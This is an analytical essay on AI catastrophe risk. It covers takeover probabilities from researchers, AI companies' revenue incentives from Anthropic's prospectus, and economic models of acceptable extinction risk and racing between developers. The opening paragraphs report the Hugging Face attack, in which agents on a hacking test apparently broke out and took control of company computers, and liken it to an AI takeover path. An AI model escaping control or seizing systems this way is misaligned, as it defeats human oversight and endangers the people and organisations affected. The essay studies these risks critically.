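The agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a hacking test, so the incidents don't show that scientific ability brings hacking ability with it. A model that broke out of a chemistry laboratory while looking for a drug would be much better evidence of that. The incidents also don't show what the agents could have done against defenders who were expecting them.

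According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not have the ambition to take over completely. Both differences concern what the agents were trying to do, but there is also a large gap in ability between controlling some of a company's computers and defeating the governments that could turn them off.

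### Where informed people place the threshold

Christiano's statements in November 2026 attracted a lot of attention because of his background as leader of alignment research at OpenAI and head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He said he was speaking only for himself.

In his first lecture he said "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

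In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano described an AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and he thought the takeover risk would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed.

If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, a takeover risk of more than 10 percent and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that building it would lead to a takeover within the same year more than 30 percent of the time. So he treats superintelligence as past the threshold for causing a catastrophe, but doesn't treat disaster as certain. The numbers are rough, and he said they rest only on subjective opinion, with no quantitative model or set of comparable events behind them.

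Paul Christiano is worried about AI systems that would be much better than humans at almost everything. He doesn't claim that today's models are already past that threshold. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described a decade ago, except for the timing.

The results in mathematics are one reason the timing changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. BetaKit quotes him calling the surge "an extremely alarming warning shot" and asking what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and that a shortage of computing power could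 slow its progress, but it also gets far more investment. The proofs alarm Christiano, then, because of what they suggest about AI research. An AI that can prove theorems may not be dangerous, but if it can also design much better AI, its successors might be.

Researchers disagree about how close the danger is. Antena 3 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said 10 percent was not unreasonable. The researcher Gary Marcus thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out.

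Mowshowitz's view is between theirs. He agrees there is a real risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but in a mid-November post as thezvi, he said that people had changed their minds too much in response to recent news, and that the world might still look mostly normal in 2029. He also complained that people were using important terms without defining them.

If the danger threshold lies where AI becomes much better than people at almost everything, a system could probably find many new medicines, and perhaps even cure most cancers, without crossing it. But a developer that automated AI research could use the result to build systems well beyond the threshold soon afterwards.

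## What a more capable model is worth to the company that builds it

The argument's fourth premise is that building a system past the danger threshold is worthwhile for its builder, even counting the risk. Nobody can yet observe what such a system would earn. But several companies sell frontier models, and one of them, Anthropic, published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of its initial public offering. Those accounts, along with research on prices and customers, give a fair idea of what a company gains when it replaces its best model with a better one.

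### How quickly an advantage wears off

The price of any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given score on standard AI tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper chips, more efficient models and competition between sellers all contribute. AI companies have no equivalent of the patent that lets a drug company sell the same pill for years without a direct competitor.

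Zhu (2026), however, looked at the price per completed task rather than the price of passing a test, and reached a contrary finding. The two measures can differ because most developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens on a job, the customer saves nothing. According to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), Anthropic says that a model it launched in September completes tasks 40 percent more cheaply than the one before, which is far less than a fivefold saving.

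Rivals are one reason prices fall. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at 6 to 12 months, so a leading developer can expect to lose at least half its lead within a year. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by months. Once an open-weight model matches last year's best, any company with enough computers can sell the same ability, and the original developer can't charge much more than the cost of running its model. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, lists the need to keep customers from switching to these cheaper models as one of the pressures on frontier developers.

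### What a successor adds

Suppose a developer replaces its best model every year. Each new model costs $60 million to build and earns $100 million in its first year, after running costs. If the developer skipped a year, it would save the $60 million but would have to rely on the old model for revenue while that model's price fell.

| How the old model's earnings change after a year | Old model's second-year earnings | What a successor would add that year | Gain or loss from building it |
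|---|---|---|---|
| Fall tenfold | $10 million | $90 million | +$30 million |
| Fall fivefold | $20 million | $80 million | +$20 million |
| Fall by half | $50 million | $50 million | −$10 million |
| Stay the same | $100 million | $0 | −$60 million |

If a model's earnings fall fivefold every year, skipping a year costs the developer $20 million. If they only halve, skipping the year is the better choice. The pressure to build is therefore greatest when models lose value fastest, even though each model then earns less over its lifetime ($125 million at the fivefold rate, against $200 million if earnings halve).

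Much of the $80 million that the successor adds comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, so it isn't new value to the world. If all the developers skipped the year, their old models would probably hold their price better. The figures might then look more like those in the third row, and every developer would be better off, but a developer that waited alone would still face the figures in the second row.

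The example holds the cost of a successor fixed, which favors the builder. If the next model cost $180 million and still earned $100 million, building it would be a bad investment however fast prices fell. Developers can keep paying for ever more expensive models only if the market grows too. The example also assumes that customers use no more AI when it gets cheaper. If they used five times as much at a fifth of the price, the old model's revenue would not fall, although rivals would compete for the extra business.

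### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2. American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones. The 2026 figures are therefore unaudited, although the company is legally liable if they mislead investors. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and its figure here comes from a press report.

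| | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company's filing |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company's filing |
| OpenAI, annualised, October 2026 | $50 billion | Reuters, from unnamed sources |

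Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and the company earned more in one quarter of 2026 than in its entire history through 2025. The annual and half-year figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the third-quarter figure is from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

OpenAI's figure is much weaker evidence. It comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which cites a source who told Reuters what OpenAI had said to investors while trying to raise money from them. OpenAI declined to comment. The figure is also annualised, meaning it is scaled up from a recent short period, so it isn't a record of what the company has earned in any year. OpenAI reportedly said that growth had sped up after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model, and that it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026.

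Anthropic's revenue has brought it little profit. It reported an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025 and a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the latest loss mainly to computing power it bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It also cites $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

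Of Anthropic's $104 billion loss over nine months, $94 billion is an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes that investors could convert into its shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

Selling access to existing models looks very profitable. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s S-1 Draws Reactions*, Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor, puts Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, at 85 percent, with some caveats. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, down from 201 percent a year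 earlier. If both figures are right, most of Anthropic's computing spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, presumably in large part developing new models. A company that stopped developing new models would look extremely profitable until rivals caught up.

### How much new models matter to Anthropic

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports, based on the company's prospectus, that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. Azeem Azhar, who writes a technology newsletter, concludes that new models seem to be the key to spurring growth.

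The figure overstates what the new models add. When Anthropic releases a better model, many customers move their existing work to it, and most of them would have kept paying for the old one, at least for a few months. In the worked example, the successor brings in all of the second year's earnings, but only four-fifths of them are additional. The share that Anthropic would lose by releasing no new models for six months could be much smaller than 80 percent.

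Anthropic's prices are nevertheless what one would expect from a company that keeps replacing its models. A fivefold fall over a year is a fall of about a third every quarter. But between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan, price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, or about 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue. Customers who move to each new model pay close to the old price for more ability, while the steep price declines mostly affect the models they leave behind.

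Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, from 144 percent to 47 percent. The Irish Times cites a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget that monthly revenue growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models were less useful than its rivals'. He says people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, falling behind for a few months was enough to slow the growth of a company that had been multiplying its revenue. Anthropic notes in the filing that demand may also be seasonal, and one summer of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

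Anthropic's customers can leave quickly because few have committed to stay. The Irish Times reports that 83 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from consumption, meaning that customers pay for what they use. Five customers account for about a quarter of revenue, and Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time.

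PitchBook thinks this matters less. It argues that Anthropic's advantage comes more from Claude Code, its programming agent, than from benchmark scores. Customers have built Claude Code deep into the systems that test and release their software, so replacing it would take much more than choosing a different model. Anthropic also reports that the customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, after subtracting the spending lost from those who left. If customers are that reluctant to switch, a developer could fall behind for a while without great harm, and the old model in the worked example would keep much more than a fifth of its earnings. But Anthropic was often ahead during that year, so the ninefold figure is weak evidence of how loyal customers would be to a company that fell well behind.

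### Models that help build their successors

A more capable model is also valuable to its developer before anyone buys it. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI until the improvement becomes self-reinforcing. He says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

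The worked example could change considerably if the company also uses its models internally. In that example, the new model earns $80 million a year more than the old one, or nearly $7 million a month. If the current model helps the company finish its successor three months sooner, that help is worth $20 million, which doubles the profit from building the successor. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research also gives up less than it seems to, because the model still brings in money through the work it speeds up. But if every frontier developer gains the same speed-up, none pulls ahead, and old models lose their value even sooner.

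*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a warning from the prospectus that using AI in the company's own research "may cause the capabilities of our models to advance more rapidly" than its safety work. The warning is weak evidence that the company expects this to happen, since lawyers have every reason to list whatever might go wrong. Muppidi and Hirsch count 94 pages of risks in the 335-page prospectus. But the warning also refers to the company's "increasing use" of AI in research, which describes what it already does.

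The accounts don't clearly show how much the company has gained from it so far. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, while staff numbers grew by about 170 percent. That rise mostly reflects customers buying far more of a product that takes few extra people to deliver, so it is weaker evidence of productivity than it would be in most industries. METR estimated in its October assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is more relevant evidence, though uncertain.

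### What customers get for their money

A developer's revenue can grow for some time without its customers gaining much, but probably not indefinitely. The evidence that customers are gaining is far less impressive than Anthropic's sales figures.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These survey results depend on what managers believe and choose to report. The 37 percent figure also counts small and large effects equally, so the companies that benefited may have benefited more than the year before. Still, if agents were reliably adding to profits, the share of companies reporting an effect would probably have risen at least a little.

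Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Making software also requires deciding what to build, checking that it works and persuading people to use it. Those steps haven't sped up nearly as much, so Amdahl's law would predict this pattern.

The Irish Times suggests that AI companies are still searching for a market much bigger than programming. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. That is fast for a business technology, but nearly four-fifths of firms still don't use it.

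Anthropic can prosper despite all this because customers pay by use. A software team that triples its output of code pays for the tokens whether or not anyone downloads the program. The bills are also still small enough that few finance directors have to defend them. Asianet Newsable quotes the analyst Ben Bajarin, who calculated that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are significant Anthropic customers but spend less than 0.1 percent of their expenses on it on average. Even its ten largest Fortune 500 customers spend less than 1 percent. Bajarin sees room for growth, but the low share could also mean that companies with access to the best models have so far found little worth spending on them.

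These findings could weaken or strengthen the incentive argument, depending on what holds customers back. If the obstacle is reorganising their work, a more capable model won't help them much, and it is worth less to its builder than the benchmarks suggest. But if the bottleneck is everything around the code, an AI that could also decide what to build, test it and sell it would be worth far more than one that writes even better code. Such an AI would manage whole projects, which is much closer to the kind of agent the argument is about. We can't tell from the data which obstacle matters most, and the answer probably differs between companies.

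### Whether weak returns slow the builders

Disappointing returns could intensify the race for a while, because much of the money is already committed.

Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, which is more than the $67.8 billion the company would bring in over a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can survive a bad year, but not many of them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, and considers it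 possible that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation.

According to Muppidi and Hirsch, Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. If a contract can't be cancelled, Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the computers.

Such contracts lower the additional cost of building another model. Suppose a developer must pay $35 billion next year for computers that could train a successor, and expects the successor to add only $20 billion in earnings. Signing the contract on those expectations would lose it $15 billion. Once it has signed, though, it owes the $35 billion whether or not it trains the model, and training the model recovers $20 billion of that. The developer would regret the contract, but it would have no reason to leave the computers idle.

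The developer could also rent the computers to someone else, which might pay well at the moment. Asianet Newsable quotes the investor Gavin Baker as saying that the rental price of AI chips has surged even as the price of tokens has declined. But if demand for AI disappointed everywhere, rental prices would fall too, and the developer would lose this option just when it needed it. Training a new model would then be one of the few remaining uses for the hardware, along with running existing models more cheaply.

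Over time, weak returns should reduce the push for more capable models, because developers have to keep raising money. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a global sell-off in technology shares as investors began to doubt that trillions of dollars in spending would pay off quickly. The Paypers reports that potential buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that by November some were considering $1.1 trillion. A company that can't sell shares or borrow can't sign the next round of contracts, even if it keeps using the computers it has already paid for.

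Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares closed at about $97 on November 19, the first day of trading. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought that some buyers may have been afraid of missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Such enthusiasm can keep people investing for longer than the returns justify, and it can end abruptly.

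The same pressure applies to companies that don't build frontier models. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and says frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that investment by outpacing their competitors. This slightly exaggerates the burden on developers, because companies that own data centres and rent them out will do much of the spending. The Irish Times reports that Moody's, a credit rating agency, put the off-balance-sheet commitments of the five largest of these companies at $2.8 trillion. They need customers for their computers, whichever developer wins, so they have reason to hope that models keep getting bigger and more widely used.

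### What the accounts leave open

All of this money comes from models that even the more worried researchers mostly place below the danger threshold. Revenue might level off well before models reach that threshold, if customers want cheap and reliable office work and have little use for more capable models. It might also jump, if a system could run entire companies or laboratories. The steep rise in Anthropic's sales since 2023 is consistent with either outcome, and more years of sales data would not settle the question, because the product would keep changing.

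Competition also changes the earlier comparison between staying below the threshold and crossing it, which assumed that the builder keeps the full value of whatever its AI achieves. Once several companies can do the same work, prices fall and customers keep most of the benefit. Safe work could then be enormously valuable to the world while earning its builders very little, whereas the first company to cross the threshold would have something nobody else could sell. This makes crossing more tempting than the total value of the safe work would suggest.

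The first company's lead would also wear off. If rivals followed within a year, it would have paid for the most expensive model ever built, and taken whatever risk came with being first, in return for perhaps twelve months of high prices. Earnings don't always decide whether a company goes ahead. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Nobody has sold a system past the threshold, so there are no sales figures for one. Whether a lead past that point would last longer than today's leads depends mostly on how much such a system could speed up the research that produces its successors.

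## Why developers may accept a risk of catastrophe

Developers might build an AI system even if they thought it could kill them. People often accept small risks of death in exchange for other things they want, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developers. This matters for the argument's fourth premise, because an obvious objection to it is that developers would stop if they thought a system was that dangerous, since they couldn't benefit from the revenue if they died.

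### One person's share of the risk

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people can have an incentive to use AI systems they believe are dangerous. In one of her examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that AI lawyers have bad motives of their own and that giving them work is gradually disempowering humanity. But one more client adds little to that harm, so the person hires the AI lawyer and saves $9,900.

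Suppose 300 million people can each save about $10,000 by hiring an AI, and if they all do, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them die. Each client then adds about one chance in 3 billion. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a typical American figure of about $10 million for the value of a 40-year-old's life. At that value, the added risk from one client's decision costs that client about a third of a cent and all 300 million people together about $1 million. A selfish client will hire the AI, although the total cost is about 100 times the saving.

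In Grace's other example, which is closer to a developer's position, someone can deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. They believe that some model will eventually threaten humanity's existence, but they see only a 1 percent chance that this is the one. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is less bad to them than losing a tenth of their career. If calling off the project would hurt their career more than that, they deploy the model.

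The choice to deploy becomes easier if others are likely to go ahead. If there is a 90 percent chance that another company will soon deploy an equally dangerous model, calling off the project removes only a tenth of the risk. The person then weighs a hundredth of a career against the same sacrifice. When everyone reasons like this, the risks add up. If 70 such models are deployed, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is slightly over 50 percent.

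Grace adds that in many scenarios the disaster comes decades after the decisions that caused it, and that people care less about strangers in the future than about themselves today. It is harder to be that detached about an AI takeover within three years, which Christiano warns is possible.

Her argument works best for small risks. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, and many careers are worth far more. By the same formula, avoiding a 30 percent chance is worth $3 million, and probably more, since most people want much better odds before taking a risk that large. Someone who thought the risk was that high would have selfish reasons to stop, unless they believed the disaster would happen anyway or that the benefits justified the risk.

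### When growth is worth a risk of extinction

Jones asks how much risk society should accept if AI could make everyone much richer. In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society should keep the AI running as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

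In Jones's example, running the AI for another year brings the average American a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent, so running the AI is worthwhile. If the chance is 2 percent, the risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent, and society should switch the AI off at once. Jones says he made up both risks. Nobody knows the real one, and the answer depends heavily on it.

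As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. At a 1 percent yearly risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

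With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

In a second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces the risk of extinction only once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that Jones finds worth taking.

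| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because it adds little to the value of a life. On a scale where death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6, a life with infinite consumption scores only 7. That one-point gain would be worth a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth would bring half of the gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7 percent.

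Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1 percent. At a combined 2 percent, the future is worth 50 years of life today. If AI halves the death rate, the combined rate falls to 1.5 percent and the future is worth about 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for sure, so longer lives alone justify a 25 percent risk of extinction, whatever the value of γ.

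This is the strongest formal version of the idea that some goals are worth the danger. It suggests that greater wealth justifies only a few percent risk of catastrophe unless γ is close to 1, while medicine can justify a risk of one in four.

The result depends on comparing dangerous AI with no advanced AI. If narrow tools could safely deliver half of the reduction in deaths, the remaining gain in lifespan would justify a risk of 14 percent instead of 25. Halving the death rate is also an optimistic assumption. If the AI only cured cancer, and this prevented a sixth of all deaths, the longer lives would justify a risk of about 8 percent by the same arithmetic.

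Jones acknowledges that he leaves out investment in safety, and that it may be best to delay using AI until researchers can make it less risky. He also describes what would be best for society, not for a company. A company's earnings show that it keeps only part of the gain, but it also bears only part of the loss.

Jones expects people with low incomes to be more willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption benefits them more. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), similarly suggests that poorer countries might tolerate more risk if AI greatly raised their living standards. Few of the companies that would take the risk are in those countries.

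### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes much further than Jones. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

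(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent. The size of the medical gain matters a great deal. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

In practice, waiting might make the launch safer. Bostrom's model allows for this by assuming that safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate, while people go on dying at the normal rate in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

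p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

| Share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes | Risk at which to launch | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
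| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year and the risk has fallen to 19 percent, another year of waiting would lower it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, most of whom would have survived the launch, so waiting no longer helps. Waiting is pointless if research lowers the risk slowly, and the wait is short if research lowers it quickly.

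The formula gives different answers for different people. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, someone who expects to live another 20 years should want to launch when the risk falls to 32 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, though a grandparent might prefer to wait for the grandchildren's sake.

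He then makes the model more realistic, for example by giving less weight to distant years and allowing for safety tests. Long delays are still rarely the best choice in the model. He suggests moving quickly until advanced AI exists and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it widely, because researchers will learn fastest once they can study the real system. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

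### Whose lives the calculations count

Both models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. By Bostrom's simplest formula, it would therefore be worth launching a system that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity if the survivors could expect to live for 1,400 years. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, and hardly anyone would accept it, so the 97 percent figure does little to settle how much risk is acceptable.

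Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Counting future generations strengthens the case for patience, because they lose little from a delay. If humanity has another 10,000 years, a 50-year delay uses up about half a percent of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Bostrom cites his own 2003 finding that, when future people count, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

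Jones does count future generations, and the effect surprised him. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. But if AI halves the death rate, giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too. This result again assumes that the only choice is between dangerous AI now and no advanced AI ever. If people could build a safer system 50 years later, nearly all future generations would get the longer lives without anyone taking the greater risk now.

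Neither calculation accounts for consent. A surgical patient agrees to the operation, but a few companies would be deciding for about eight billion people. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter expected people to cite it as a general case for acceleration, even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that a complicated moral question may need splitting into parts, and that the interests of living people are one part. That is a reasonable defence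 of the paper as research, but a company could still quote the 97 percent figure to justify taking the risk.

### A race between two companies

A developer who finds the risk too high may still fear that a rival will accept it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race in which companies can trade safety for speed.

Each company has an ability to build advanced AI, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A company gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity: when e is 0, companies don't care who wins, and when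 e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two companies, µ and e are both 1, and neither company knows its own ability or the other's. Both start with full safety, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, an expected gain of 0.01 points. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, an expected loss of 0.005 points. Lowering safety therefore leaves it better off by 0.005 points on average, and the other company has the same incentive.

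As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. When both safety levels reach 0.5, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point gains a company only 0.005 points, the same amount it loses by cutting safety to do so, and the companies stop cutting. The chance of a disaster is then 50 percent, and each company can expect 0.25 points, compared with 0.5 if neither had cut.

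With n companies, the chance of disaster in this case is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table's other columns use the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive for companies that know more.

| | Nobody knows any company's ability | Each company knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, with half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
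| The same as the first row, but ability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same as the first row, with five companies | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between companies makes the race safer. The race is also safer when ability matters more to winning, because cutting corners then gains a company less. More companies usually make the race more dangerous, except when each company knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case, only weak companies take big risks, and a weak company is unlikely to beat many rivals.

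More surprisingly, information can lead companies to take more risk. A company that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to choose less safety. If everyone knows everyone's ability and e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Frontier developers today are probably closest to this case, since they can roughly judge their rivals' abilities from public benchmarks and frequent releases.

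The model assumes that the first company to finish takes everything and that safety work always slows a company down. If customers avoided unsafe products or courts held companies liable for them, companies would have less reason to cut corners. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the rewards of moving first can make companies deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But it also finds that a company may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments.

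### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. As the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Above a certain number, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

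Suppose success is worth 100 to the company that achieves it, a disaster costs every company 900, and the first AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. A company alone in the market would expect 80 from success and minus 180 from disaster, a total of minus 100, so it would not build. Now suppose ten equally strong companies are racing and one considers dropping out. If it leaves, the other nine continue and the risk remains, so it expects minus 180. If it stays, the risk is the same but it has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which raises its total to minus 172. It therefore stays, although every company would prefer that nobody built AGI.

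UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda in its account of the research as saying that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The research also offers an explanation for why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. They could benefit from rules that slowed everyone, but might not benefit from slowing down alone.

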